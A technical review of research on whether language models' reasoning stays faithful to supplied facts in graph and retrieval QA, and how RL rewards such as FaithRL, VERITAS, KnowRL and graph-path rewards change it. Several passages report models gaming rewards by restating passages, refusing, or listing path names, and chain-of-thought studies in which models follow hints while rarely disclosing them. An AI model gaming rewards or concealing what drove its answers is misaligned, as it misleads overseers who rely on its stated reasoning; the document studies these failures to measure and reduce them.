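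In *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment*, Li, Han and colleagues (2025) ruled out retrieval failures by always supplying the triples that lead to the answer. They gave Llama-2-7B 5,000 single-hop questions about films, each with about 20 triples. The model answered without a chain of thought, and the researchers counted wrong answers as hallucinations.

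They took two measurements from inside the model. The first uses attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier word affects the next one. This measure is the answer's attention to the answer path minus its attention to everything else, averaged across the network. The second, semantic alignment, measures how closely the model's internal representation of each answer word matches its representation of the most similar relevant triple. The table splits the responses at the median of each measure and shows how many were wrong.

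| Attention to the answer path | High alignment | Low alignment |
|---|---|---|
| High | 9.5% | 10.9% |
| Low | 5.0% | 22.2% |

Wrong answers were more common when alignment was low, which fits the idea that the model had failed to take in the triples. The attention results are harder to explain: high attention to the answer path went with half as many errors when alignment was low, but almost twice as many when it was high. Li and colleagues describe high attention to the path as over-reliance on a shortcut, but for a single-hop question the path is simply the triple that contains the answer, so the model should attend to it.

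Li and colleagues only observed the two measures they call drivers of hallucination. To test for a cause, they would have to alter the attention or the representations and see whether the answers changed. The measures are also weak predictors. A detector based on both scored 0.66 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding simple features of the text, such as its length and the number of commas, raised the score to 0.83. Zhu and colleagues' detector also uses attention, along with the meaning of the relations and the structure of the graph. It outperformed 15 other methods, but it could do so without measuring what causes the errors.

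Neither study compared models before and after RL. In Sun and Kazakov's RL-trained system, misreading caused far fewer errors than failed searches. Misreading may matter more in systems that put many triples in the prompt, where the model must pick out the relevant ones itself.

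## What does answer accuracy fail to show?

The Memory and Kraków chains both reach the correct answer to the river question, so accuracy doesn't show whether a model used the supplied facts or whether its reasoning was true. After RL, accuracy can rise because the model reads the context better, recalls more or has found a shortcut. Other measures can help distinguish these causes, but they are also prone to error.

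### Faithful answers after unfaithful reasoning

Nie and colleagues, whose small model gave many faithful answers but few faithful chains of thought, tested a second model in the same way. Both had to answer questions about news articles from the NewsQA dataset using only the article. The judge, Qwen3-32B, could label a transition such as "Wait, I need to think" as neutral, which didn't count against the chain. These are the results before any further training:

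| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers faithful to the article | 67.40% | 92.00% |
| Chains with no unfaithful sentence | 6.00% | 28.35% |
| Chains with no unfaithful key step | 39.11% | 52.93% |
| Unfaithful sentences when the answer was right | 21.03% | 8.26% |
| Unfaithful sentences when the answer was wrong | 40.64% | 19.72% |

The 6% figure is so low partly because one unfaithful sentence fails the whole chain. If each sentence had an independent 21% chance of being unfaithful, only about 6% of twelve-sentence chains would be entirely faithful. Longer chains fail more often for the same reason, and RL can make chains longer. A study of RL should therefore report the share of unfaithful sentences as well as the share of entirely faithful chains.

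To find the key steps, Nie and colleagues used perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. They masked one sentence at a time in the article and the chain, and recorded how much the perplexity of the later text rose. Starting from the answer, they picked the reasoning sentence whose removal raised the answer's perplexity most. They then found the earlier sentence that most affected that one, and continued back until they reached the article. For the river question, the search might go from "Vistula" to "Warsaw lies on the Vistula", then to "she was born in Warsaw", and finally to the triple about her birthplace.

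This search keeps only one sentence at each stage, so it can miss a step that depends on two facts, such as comparing two birth dates. It can also miss a sentence that the model repeats, because the copy remains when the original is masked.

Key steps were only slightly more faithful than sentences overall. In the smaller model's chains with right answers, 19.28% of key steps were unfaithful, compared with 21.03% of all sentences. The rise from 6% to 39.11% therefore seems to come mostly from counting fewer sentences.

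Sentences in chains with wrong answers were about twice as likely to be unfaithful, so accuracy is some evidence of how faithful the reasoning is. But whether a single answer is correct is a poor guide to whether its chain is faithful.

### Can a harmless false step cause errors on other questions?

The false birthplace in the Kraków chain doesn't affect the answer about the river, but it would matter to someone who asked where Marie Curie was born. Nie and colleagues tested whether such errors carry over to other questions. For each correct answer whose reasoning contained an unfaithful step, they had GPT-5.2 write five new questions about the same article, based on that step. The model under test tried each question five times, and the researchers kept the question with the most errors. On the resulting set, 59.48% of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers were unfaithful, as were 48.75%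 of Qwen3-1.7B's.

Keeping the hardest of five questions inflates these figures. On ordinary NewsQA questions, 32.6% of the smaller model's answers and 8% of Qwen's were unfaithful. If the new questions were all just as hard as these, and the same attempts were used to choose the questions and compute the final score, keeping the hardest of five would raise the rates to about 57% and 23%. Selection could then explain nearly all of the smaller model's result, but less than half of Qwen's.

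The questions were probably also harder, because GPT-5.2 had instructions to reuse the misleading cue, add at least one more distraction and make the right answer depend on at least two facts. A comparison set written in the same way from faithful steps would show how much the false steps contributed to the errors. Without one, the test shows that a determined questioner can often find a question the model gets wrong, but not how often a false step leads to errors in ordinary use.

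### Four measures to report with accuracy

The table defines four measures that can supplement accuracy and applies them to the river question.

| Measure | What it counts | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-level support | Sentences in the chain that the supplied facts support | The triples support neither claim in the Kraków chain | True facts from memory count as errors |
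| Knowledge Grounded Rate | Credit for each answer: 1 if it comes from the graph, 0.5 if from the graph and memory, 0 if from memory | Finding Warsaw in the graph and recalling the river earns 0.5 | Wrong answers can earn full credit |
| Citation of triples | Answers that cite a triple supporting them | "Vistula" cites (Warsaw, lies on, Vistula) | The model may have known the answer and looked for a match |
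| Deleting or editing steps | Answers that change when an experimenter alters the reasoning | Changing "Warsaw" to "Poznań" should change the answer to "Warta" | A model that notices the error seems to ignore its own reasoning |

### When accuracy and grounding rise together

*Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) introduced the Knowledge Grounded Rate. Its system, CCoR, prompts an existing model to explore a graph and involves no RL. One example asks which American directors have worked with winners of the Best Actor Oscar. Earlier systems might find the directors in the graph but judge their nationality from memory, and so wrongly include the British director Tom Hooper. CCoR looks up nationality in the graph too. If that second search fails, the model filters the directors from memory, and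 the rate gives the answer half credit. If the first search fails, the model answers from memory and gets no credit.

In August 2026, Liu and colleagues reported that accuracy and grounding improve together. These are their results for GPT-4.1-mini on ComplexWebQuestions:

| Method | F1 | Knowledge Grounded Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no graph | 32.1 | 0 |
| Reasoning, no graph | 35.2 | 0 |
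| Think-on-Graph | 41.2 | 30.3 |
| Plan-on-Graph | 42.2 | 37.1 |
| CCoR | 57.8 | 69.1 |

Removing three of CCoR's components one after another also lowered both scores each time, until F1 reached 42.8 and the grounded rate 29.8.

CCoR's design partly explains this pattern. When a search fails, CCoR falls back on memory, which lowers the grounded rate and is also less accurate on these questions. F1 and the grounded rate can still change by very different amounts. On 500 questions with extra conditions, replacing GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-5.4-mini raised CCoR's F1 by only 2.8 points but its grounded rate by 15.4. On WebQSP, the easier question set, GPT-4.1-mini reached an F1 of 47.7 without a graph.

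The grounded rate also doesn't show whether the right answers were the grounded ones. Suppose a system answers 50 questions correctly from memory and 50 incorrectly from completed graph searches. Its F1 and grounded rate are both 50%, although no answer is both right and grounded. Liu and colleagues also report Faithful-F1, which multiplies the two scores and would be 25% here rather than zero. Calculating the grounded rate separately for right answers would avoid this problem.

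Accuracy is a fair proxy for use of the graph when the same model answers the same questions under each method and can rarely answer them from memory. Its score without the graph then shows roughly how much memory contributes, and most of any improvement over that score must come from the graph. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru's questions are about fictional drugs, so a model can almost never answer them from memory.

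Comparing a model's accuracy on public facts before and after RL usually doesn't show whether it relies on the facts in its context, because RL can also improve its memory. For example, two of Sun and Kazakov's RL-trained models were about equally accurate, although their correct-via-tool rates differed a hundredfold.

### Mistakes by judges and scoring programs

When a measure depends on an automated judge, the judge's mistakes make it less accurate. In *Task Matters*, Sun and colleagues asked whether GPT-4o could grade answers without its own knowledge interfering. In one test, a deliberately absurd passage said that toothache could be treated at home with sandpaper and motor oil. The question was whether someone could treat a toothache without a dentist, and the reference answer was "Yes". A model's answer agreed with the reference by repeating the passage's advice, but GPT-4o marked the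 answer incorrect because the advice was dangerous.

On 50 examples, GPT-4o's agreement with human graders had a Cohen's kappa of 0.79, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The humans' agreement with one another was 0.90. The sample is small, but errors from a judge that relies on its own memory would matter a great deal in a test with altered triples. If a triple puts Warsaw on the Danube, such a judge may reject "Danube" and make the model seem to follow its context less often than it does. The judge could also reject an answer based on a correct update from a company's graph.

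A judge can also count true facts that a model recalls from memory as hallucinations. Nie and colleagues told their judge, Qwen3-32B, to treat the article as the only source of truth, so their figures can include such facts, as can Zhu and colleagues' hallucination rate. Separating these facts from invented ones requires a second check against outside evidence.

Nie and colleagues compared a different automated checker, which they use to score steps during training, with human labels on 200 responses. Its precision was 86% and its recall 83%, so about one in seven of its flags was wrong and it missed about one in six errors. The comparison didn't cover Qwen3-32B, whose judgments produced the 6% figure. Even a judge that wrongly flagged only 5% of good sentences would fail almost half of all perfect twelve-sentence chains.

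Scoring without a judge has different problems. F1 for text compares the words in an answer with those in the reference. If the reference is "Vistula", the answer "Vistula river in Poland" scores only 40 out of 100 because of its three extra words. This may help explain why the smaller model's F1 on NewsQA was only 34.14, although the judge found 67.40% of its answers faithful. Some of those answers may also have been true to the article without answering the question.

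Matching whole entities can be just as strict. One of Liu and colleagues' questions is which team with the fight song "Bow Down to Washington" Nate Robinson played for. The reference answer is "Washington Huskies football". Three systems answered "University of Washington" and scored zero, the same score as for an unrelated team. The way a program extracts answers can also change which condition looks better, as Canedo's reversed result showed. Hand-checking a sample of answers from before and after RL would show whether such errors affect one model more than the other.

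### Editing the reasoning

Changing a model's reasoning can test whether that reasoning affects its answer. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) inserted a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer at the start of a model's reasoning, then let the model continue. For the river question, the inserted argument might be that Marie Curie was born in Poznań, which lies on the Warta.

An output passes the test if it meets two conditions:

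- The answer agrees with the reasoning, both with and without the inserted argument. If the model changes its position, it must explain what was wrong.
- The inserted argument changes the conclusion of either the reasoning or the answer.

A common failure is the "silent correction", in which the model starts from Poznań but answers "Vistula" without explaining the change. Across twelve open reasoning models and seven kinds of task, 49.7% of outputs failed the test, with failures most common in coding and mathematics. The researchers used an AI judge to identify each conclusion. The judge agreed closely with people, scoring an F1 of 0.95 on a sample of about 1,000 decisions.

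After accounting for differences between models and tasks, Han and colleagues found almost no correlation between accuracy and faithfulness (0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.31). The study's design helps explain this. The inserted argument always supports a wrong answer, so a model that follows it can count as faithful but gets the question wrong.

The second condition also penalises good behaviour. If the model openly rejects the Poznań argument and returns to its original reasoning and answer, the output fails because neither conclusion has changed. A low score can therefore mean that the model ignores its reasoning or that it is good at catching mistakes.

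This makes the results on RL harder to interpret. Han and colleagues compared publicly released versions of two seven-billion-parameter models:

| Training | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.33% | 65.87% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.05% | 61.38% |
| RL only | 58.74% | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then RL | 46.32% | 50.93% |

The share of faithful outputs was 10 to 14 points lower when RL was added after supervised training, while RL alone hardly changed it. Some of the drop could occur because RL makes models better at resisting bad arguments. Counting the corrections models state openly separately from those they make silently would show how much of the drop this explains. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) also found that faithfulness often declined during RL in models that work with both images and text.

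### Why citing a triple doesn't show what drove the answer

Even a chain of thought that quotes the right triples may leave out what produced the answer. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested for such omissions by adding cues such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D" to multiple-choice questions. They counted only cases where the model chose another option without the cue and switched to the cued option with it. A judge then checked whether the chain of thought described the cue's influence, and repeating the professor's opinion wasn't enough.

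DeepSeek-R1 described the professor's influence in 59% of these cases, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3. But R1's rate depended heavily on the cue. It was 34% for a long argument in favour of one option, 25% for a black square marking an option, and close to zero when the user replied, "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?"

Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025 with several kinds of hint. Its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and R1 did so in 39%. The reasoning chains that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

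To test the effect of RL, Anthropic also trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with outcome rewards on difficult mathematics and coding problems. The model mentioned hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a separate experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose these answers more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test settings they admitted using the hint less than 2% of the time.

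*Faithfulness as Information Flow*, a later paper from May 2026, tested a model on questions with wrong hints during RL training on ordinary maths problems without hints. As training went on, the model's responses became less likely to acknowledge the hints it had followed. The two studies used different models and problems, so it is unclear whether RL generally makes models more likely to disclose such influences.

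Another experiment in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* shows how accuracy can hide a shortcut. The researchers used RL to train a one-billion-parameter model on arithmetic problems with a hint that was right 75% of the time. The model reached about 75% accuracy, which it could get by copying the hint, and it seldom mentioned the hint in its reasoning. Questions with wrong hints exposed the shortcut, because the model increasingly gave the hinted answer.

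Blocking a model's access to its own reasoning doesn't always reveal such shortcuts. On questions where a hint changed the answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. But when the researchers stopped each model from using its reasoning to produce the answer, Qwen's answer probabilities changed less than DeepSeek's, so by that measure Qwen seemed to depend less on its reasoning. This may be because the prompt already contained enough information for Qwen to reach the same answer.

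A remembered answer could affect a model as a hint does, and the model could then cite a triple that happens to agree. The cue tests make this plausible but don't measure how often it happens. A professor's opinion also differs from a triple in that the prompt may tell the model to use the triple. Anthropic adds that its questions were easy enough for models to answer without a chain of thought, and that harder tasks might force them to write down what they rely on.

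Altering the cited triple tests more directly whether it determined the answer. But a model that follows the altered triple may still answer from memory when its memory agrees with the graph.

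## Which changes to training keep reasoning tied to the supplied facts?

An outcome reward gives the Reading and Kraków chains equal credit, so several teams have tried rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer. Two of their methods compare the reasoning with facts the model can see. FaithRL, from Nie and colleagues, uses a passage in the prompt, and VERITAS, from *Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025), uses search results.

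Three other studies use the facts only during training, to check the model's reasoning. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) checks it against a knowledge base. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (Kansal and Jha, 2026) and *Repair Before Reinforce* (Fonseka and Jha, 2026) compare it with paths in a medical knowledge graph. These studies aim to teach the model to answer without the knowledge base or graph, rather than to read one. If the training works, supplying the graph later should help less.

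| Method | What earns a reward besides a right answer | An easy way to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| FaithRL | Sentences that the passage supports | Restate the passage |
| VERITAS | Reasoning that uses the search results and contains the answer | Write summaries that the judge accepts |
| KnowRL | Refusals, and a high share of claims that the knowledge base supports | Refuse, and make few claims |
| Path rewards | Words from the names on the graph path | List the names |

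### Scoring each sentence and rewriting from the first bad one

FaithRL is a version of GRPO. For each question, it works like this:

1. The model writes eight attempts.
2. HHEM-2.1, a small model that checks whether one text supports another, labels each sentence of the reasoning as faithful or unfaithful to the passage.
3. The trainer cuts each chain just before its first unfaithful sentence, and the model writes a new continuation from there. If a chain has no unfaithful sentence, the model writes a fresh attempt instead, so the group always contains 16.
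4. If an attempt's answer is wrong, all its text gets a reward of −1. If the answer is right, the answer gets +1, each faithful sentence gets +1 and each unfaithful one gets −1. Penalties for repetition then reduce some of these rewards.
5. The trainer subtracts the average reward of all the word-fragments in the group, which gives each fragment its advantage.

The cut gives the trainer two attempts with the same opening, so any difference in their rewards must come from what follows. If the original attempt receives R and the new one receives R′, the opening's average reward is (R + R′)/2. The new ending receives (R′ − R)/2 more than that average, and the original ending receives the same amount less.

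Suppose a model has the four triples about Marie Curie. It writes that she married Pierre Curie, that she was born in Kraków and that Kraków lies on the Vistula. The trainer cuts the chain before the claim about her birth, and the model tries again from there, this time taking her birthplace, Warsaw, from the triples. If the group contained only these two attempts and every sentence were equally long, the average reward would be 0.5.

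| Text | Attempt | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She married Pierre Curie." | Both | +1 | +0.5 |
| "She was born in Kraków." | Original | −1 | −1.5 |
| "Kraków lies on the Vistula." | Original | −1 | −1.5 |
| "She was born in Warsaw." | New | +1 | +0.5 |
| "Warsaw lies on the Vistula." | New | +1 | +0.5 |
| Answer: Vistula | Both | +1 | +0.5 |

FaithRL discourages both sentences about Kraków because the triples contain neither, even though the one about its river is true. It encourages the sentence about Pierre Curie as much as the one about Warsaw, although only the Warsaw sentence helps answer the question.

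### What FaithRL improved

Nie and colleagues trained three small models and tested them on five sets of questions with passages. The table gives the average F1 and the average percentage of answers that a separate judge, Qwen3-32B, found faithful to the passage. FSPO is the method that adds an average sentence score to the reward for the whole chain.

| Training | DeepSeek 1.5B: faithful | F1 | Qwen3 0.6B: faithful | F1 | Qwen3 1.7B: faithful | F1 |
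|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.20 | 44.87 | 81.32 | 60.21 | 90.12 | 69.25 |
| GRPO | 77.29 | 38.71 | 80.00 | 63.73 | 81.80 | 69.90 |
| FSPO | 69.50 | 54.17 | 81.69 | 61.54 | 90.18 | 69.45 |
| FaithRL | 79.77 | 62.28 | 83.54 | 65.08 | 91.46 | 73.69 |

The effect of an outcome reward on faithfulness depends on the starting model, even with the same questions and algorithm. Plain GRPO made the DeepSeek model's answers more faithful but lowered their F1. That drop is odd for a method that rewards right answers, but wordier answers lower F1 and might explain some of it. In the larger Qwen model, GRPO lowered faithfulness by more than 8 points and hardly changed F1.

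FaithRL had the best averages for all three models, but it helped the weakest model far more than the others. It raised the larger Qwen model's faithfulness by only 1.3 points compared with no training.

The resampling seems to matter more than the sentence scores. When Nie and colleagues kept the scores but removed the resampling, the DeepSeek model's faithfulness was 67.19%, barely above the untrained model's and 10 points below that of plain GRPO. They don't report results for resampling with an outcome reward alone, so it's unclear whether the sentence scores add little or are essential to the combination.

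The reasoning also improved. In NewsQA chains that reached the right answer, the share of unfaithful sentences fell from 21.03% to 7.52% for the DeepSeek model and from 8.26% to 5.40% for the larger Qwen model.

### Did the outcome reward make the reasoning worse?

Nie and colleagues conclude that plain GRPO makes reasoning less faithful while making answers more faithful. Their direct evidence is a single training curve for the DeepSeek model on NewsQA, which shows a fall in the share of reasoning chains with no unfaithful sentence. But that share was only 6% before training, so it can't have fallen by more than six percentage points.

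Shorter responses may explain part of the drop, since responses during training averaged 1,027 tokens under GRPO and 337 under FaithRL. The share of unfaithful sentences depends less on length, but Nie and colleagues report it only for the untrained models and FaithRL.

The researchers also tested the trained models on the difficult questions that GPT-5.2 had written from the original models' unfaithful steps. Plain GRPO raised the share of faithful answers from 40.52% to 52.94% for the DeepSeek model and from 52.25% to 62.16% for the larger Qwen model. The researchers had picked the questions that the original models most often got wrong, so almost any change to a model would look like progress, and these gains don't show that GRPO repaired the faulty reasoning. The comparison between GRPO and FaithRL is fairer, and FaithRL did better, with 65.54% for the DeepSeek model and 68.10% for the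 Qwen model.

### Copying the passage

A model can earn FaithRL's sentence rewards by restating the passage. In a training example from Nie and colleagues, the question was whether the director of *Wild City* or the director of *Codine* was born earlier. The model repeatedly stated who had directed each film, often adding that this "aligns with" the information provided. It mentioned dates for both directors but never compared them.

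To discourage repetition, FaithRL compares each sentence with the earlier one most similar to it. If the two are nearly identical, the sentence loses 0.2 for each time the chain has returned to that earlier sentence. Without this penalty, the DeepSeek model's faithfulness and F1 were one to two points lower. The penalty does not catch irrelevant facts, so a model that recited a different useless triple in each sentence, such as Pierre Curie's birthplace, would still receive the reward.

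FaithRL's results also depend on the choice of checker. When Nie and colleagues replaced HHEM-2.1 with Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model, the larger Qwen model's share of faithful answers fell from 90.12% before training to 83.36% after it. The extra checking can also slow training. The DeepSeek model took 32.9 hours of processor time to train with FaithRL, compared with 23.5 with GRPO, although FaithRL was faster for both Qwen models because their responses became so short.

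These tests could not detect a model that quotes the passage but answers from memory. The passages support the right answers, and the questions come from public datasets, so the passage and the model's memory often lead to the same answer. Nie and colleagues didn't alter the passages or report the trained models' scores without them. They also used only text, so it is unknown how well the method works with triples.

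### Rewarding the use of search results

Zhou and colleagues started with Search-R1, the text-search system whose reward depends on the final answer. In Search-R1 and similar systems, they measured whether each query follows from the thought before it, whether the thought after a search uses the results, and whether the last thought supports the answer. Search-R1's queries mostly followed from its thoughts, but it used the search results less reliably. On HotpotQA, a judge accepted only 56% of the thoughts after a search as using the results.

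VERITAS adds two small terms to the reward:

R = exact match + 0.05 × use of results + 0.02 × answer found in the last thought

A 14-billion-parameter model trained to imitate Claude 3.7 Sonnet's judgments scores the use of results. Its scores matched one researcher's labels on 91 of 100 examples. A simple text search checks whether the last thought contains the answer.

The table gives averages over seven question sets. All the systems are built on the same seven-billion-parameter base model. The format-reward row is for an existing version of Search-R1 that was also rewarded for formatting its output correctly.

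| Reward | Exact match | Thoughts that use the results | Answers found in the last thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 43.1% | 60.8% | 80.8% |
| Answer and format | 43.6% | 36.3% | 15.0% |
| Answer and use of results | 44.7% | 69.7% | 86.9% |
| All of VERITAS | 44.5% | 69.3% | 87.0% |

The format reward left accuracy almost unchanged but made the written reasoning much worse. After a search, the model often wrote its next query without commenting on the results, and it tended to keep searching until it reached the limit. It probably still used the results, since its accuracy didn't fall.

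VERITAS improved the written reasoning and slightly improved accuracy. Three runs with the reward for using results averaged 44.2%, 44.6% and 44.5%, so random variation between training runs probably doesn't explain the whole gain in accuracy. Rewarding only the use of results also made the answer appear in the last thought more often, and the increase was as large as when that was rewarded directly.

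Rewarding the model for using results from the start of training, rather than later, made it use them more often but slightly lowered its accuracy. Zhou and colleagues used the answer reward alone for the first pass through the training data, then phased in the others. With this schedule, 69.7% of thoughts used the results and exact match was 44.7%. When the reward for using results applied from the first training step, the figures were 76.6% and 43.3%, which they describe as the model learning to "hack" the reward. That accuracy is still about the same as with the answer reward alone, so a developer who cares most about traceable reasoning might prefer the early reward. The delay also removed most of the benefit on some multi-hop questions. On one such set, the share of thoughts that used the results was 34.9% with the answer reward alone, 35.4% with the delayed reward and 59.5% with the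 early one.

The larger concern is that some of the improvement could reflect phrasing that the judge model scores highly, because the same judge scored the use of results during training and afterwards. Zhou and colleagues used a different judge for the existing systems, but that doesn't check the scores of the models they trained with VERITAS. They kept the weights on the extra reward terms small, and found that weights above 0.05 hurt accuracy. The small weights may have helped VERITAS avoid the kind of collapse that Sun and Kazakov saw when they rewarded a model for quoting entities from the graph.

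VERITAS's measures also can't detect a model that quotes or summarises a passage accurately but takes its answer from memory, and Zhou and colleagues' main tests don't alter the evidence.

### Checking claims against a knowledge base

KnowRL aims to stop models making things up when they have no supplied facts. A checking model, GPT-4o-mini, splits the reasoning into atomic facts, which are short claims that it can verify separately. It then compares each one with the most relevant text in a knowledge base. An attempt's reward has three parts:

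- +1 if the output has the required format, and −1 if not
- +2 for a right answer, +1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer
- the share of the claims that the knowledge base supports, or 0 if there are no claims

The second part determines when guessing scores higher than refusing. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, the average number of points for answering is 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1. That is more than the 1 point for refusing only if p is more than two thirds, whereas under an ordinary outcome reward refusing never has the higher average score.

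Ren and colleagues trained two seven-billion-parameter reasoning models and tested each on 300 questions from SimpleQA. They compared KnowRL with TruthRL, which also encourages refusals but doesn't check the reasoning. The share of right answers can be calculated from the other two figures.

| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, before | 1.7% | 78.0% | 20.3% |
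| DeepSeek, TruthRL | 1.3% | 61.0% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek, KnowRL | 1.7% | 57.7% | 40.7% |
| Skywork, before | 2.3% | 76.3% | 21.3% |
| Skywork, TruthRL | 2.3% | 56.0% | 41.7% |
| Skywork, KnowRL | 2.0% | 60.3% | 37.7% |

After KnowRL, the DeepSeek model's rate of wrong answers fell by 20 percentage points because it learned to refuse more often. It answered only five of the 300 questions correctly both before and after. Refusing helps users who would otherwise receive a false answer, but checking the reasoning may have contributed little to the improvement, since TruthRL did almost as well for the DeepSeek model and better for the Skywork model. On a Chinese version of the test, however, KnowRL produced fewer wrong answers than TruthRL, by 1.7 points for one model and 9.7 for the other.

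The effect on reasoning is unclear. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the DeepSeek model's accuracy fell from 40.9% to 36.9%, while the Skywork model's rose from 37.4% to 42.4%.

A model can also earn most of the reward by saying very little. On the river question, it could write "Marie Curie was a physicist" and then refuse to answer. It would earn 3 of the 4 possible points, because its only claim is true. The reward averages over claims, so one safe statement scores as well as twenty useful ones.

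These tests supply no facts to the model, so they can't show whether it would read a triple or just quote it. But the reward for refusing could be useful with a private graph if the training included some questions whose answers are absent from the triples. Before this training, the model would also need to answer correctly from complete triples at least two thirds of the time. Otherwise, these rewards would teach it to refuse even when the triples contained the answer.

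### Using graph paths as a reward

Kansal and Jha generated multiple-choice medical questions from paths in a public graph. Each question has a known path, and the trainer rewards the model's reasoning for mentioning the names on it. Coverage is the share of the distinct words in those names that appear in the reasoning. The rewards are:

path reward = 1.2 × coverage + 0.3 if at least two of the words appear

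answer reward = +0.1 if right, −1 if wrong

The path reward can't exceed 1.5, and repetition reduces it. Fonseka and Jha use the same numbers but give the path reward only if the answer is right. The table shows both versions applied to the river question, whose path contains four words: Marie, Curie, Warsaw and Vistula. The last row is an invented attempt that includes all four words but gives the wrong river.

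| Attempt | Path words mentioned | Total, Kansal and Jha | Total, Fonseka and Jha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Memory | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Kraków | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Poznań | 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| All four words, wrong river | 4 | 0.5 | −1.0 |

In Kansal and Jha's version, a wrong answer that lists the whole path scores higher than a right answer from memory. Fonseka and Jha's condition fixes this but still doesn't penalize a false birthplace in itself, so the Kraków chain scores the same as the Memory chain. Both versions also ignore the relations between the names, so "Marie Curie never visited Warsaw" would score the same as "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw".

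Kansal and Jha trained on questions of one to three hops and tested on questions of two to five. For their 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 75.95% with supervised training alone and 83.62% when RL followed it. The gain was 7.5 points on four-hop questions and 11.1 on five-hop ones. They credit the path reward with teaching the model to combine facts, but this comparison tests RL and the path reward together. Their tests on an eight-billion-parameter model separate the two better:

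| Reward during RL | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No RL | 70.86% |
| Path only | 79.29% |
| Answer only, with the larger penalty for wrong answers | 79.54% |
| Path, and answer with no penalty | 68.03% |
| Path, and answer with the larger penalty | 82.20% |

The answer reward raised accuracy by 8.7 points, and adding the path reward raised it by another 2.7. Without a penalty for wrong answers, however, adding the path reward left the model worse than it was without RL. The path reward also did worse than the simple answer reward in all three comparisons without a supervised stage. Its benefit therefore depends heavily on the rest of the training.

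One of Kansal and Jha's examples shows that the reward can miss reasoning that reaches the right answer without following the graph path and includes an invented fact. A 17-year-old cancer patient needs help with nutrition and muscle mass, and the model correctly chooses the answer that anabolic steroids could harm a future pregnancy. The graph path runs through brain tumours and the drug hydroxycarbamide, but the model mentions neither. It also falsely states that the patient is "not yet of childbearing age".

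### Repairing single facts before RL

In September 2026, Fonseka and Jha tested whether RL works better if the model first learns the individual facts more reliably. They built graphs of about 6,000 triples each for diabetes and gastroparesis, a stomach disorder, and trained 14-billion-parameter models on one question per triple. When they then asked a new question about each triple, the models got 96% to 98% right.

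A judge model sorted the failures into faulty triples, faulty questions and real gaps in the trained model's knowledge. For each real gap, the researchers generated three, five or seven new training questions, with more for facts the model kept getting wrong. After nine or ten rounds, the models answered every remaining question correctly, partly because the researchers had removed some material, including, for each model, 20 to 47 valid facts it had repeatedly failed to learn.

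RL then trained the models on one- and two-hop questions, and the tests used questions with three to five hops. In the main comparison, RL raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.2 points without repair and by 1.3 to 3.3 points after it. This suggests that missing facts limit what RL can teach about combining them. But the repaired models had also had more training, and the study doesn't include a version with the same amount of extra training on random facts. In early trials, RL on two-hop questions alone made the model forget single facts, so the researchers mixed in one-hop questions.

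Showing the writer of the supervised questions related triples from the same source text also helped. The resulting models scored 1.5 to 3.8 points higher on the longer questions than models trained on questions from isolated triples.

The untrained model answered between 81% and 91% of the test questions, so most of them covered knowledge it had before training. Neither study compares a trained model's answers with and without triples, so their results can't show whether the model quotes triples without relying on them. The rewards also don't train the model to prefer an updated triple to its memory.

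### Rewarding citations and refusals together

For a company's private graph, a developer might want a model that cites a triple for every answer and refuses when no triple supports one. A program could reward the model for citing a triple that exists and contains the answer. But a model that already remembered the answer, such as the Vistula, could search the triples for that name, cite the match and get the reward. Adding a reward for refusals would discourage guesses, but it wouldn't prevent the model from doing this.

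To reward use of the triple, the trainer would have to vary it, as in the test that puts Warsaw on the made-up rivers Velm and Ostra. A third prompt could leave the river out. The model would earn the reward only if it answered "Velm" to the first prompt, answered "Ostra" to the second and refused to answer the third. A model that quoted the triple but answered from memory would fail, and so would one that always refused. None of the five studies tested such a reward. It would require three attempts instead of the usual one, and it could make the model too likely to accept false triples, since the share of false passages in training strongly affects how a model treats such passages later. The developer would therefore need to reserve this training for sources that the model should rely on.
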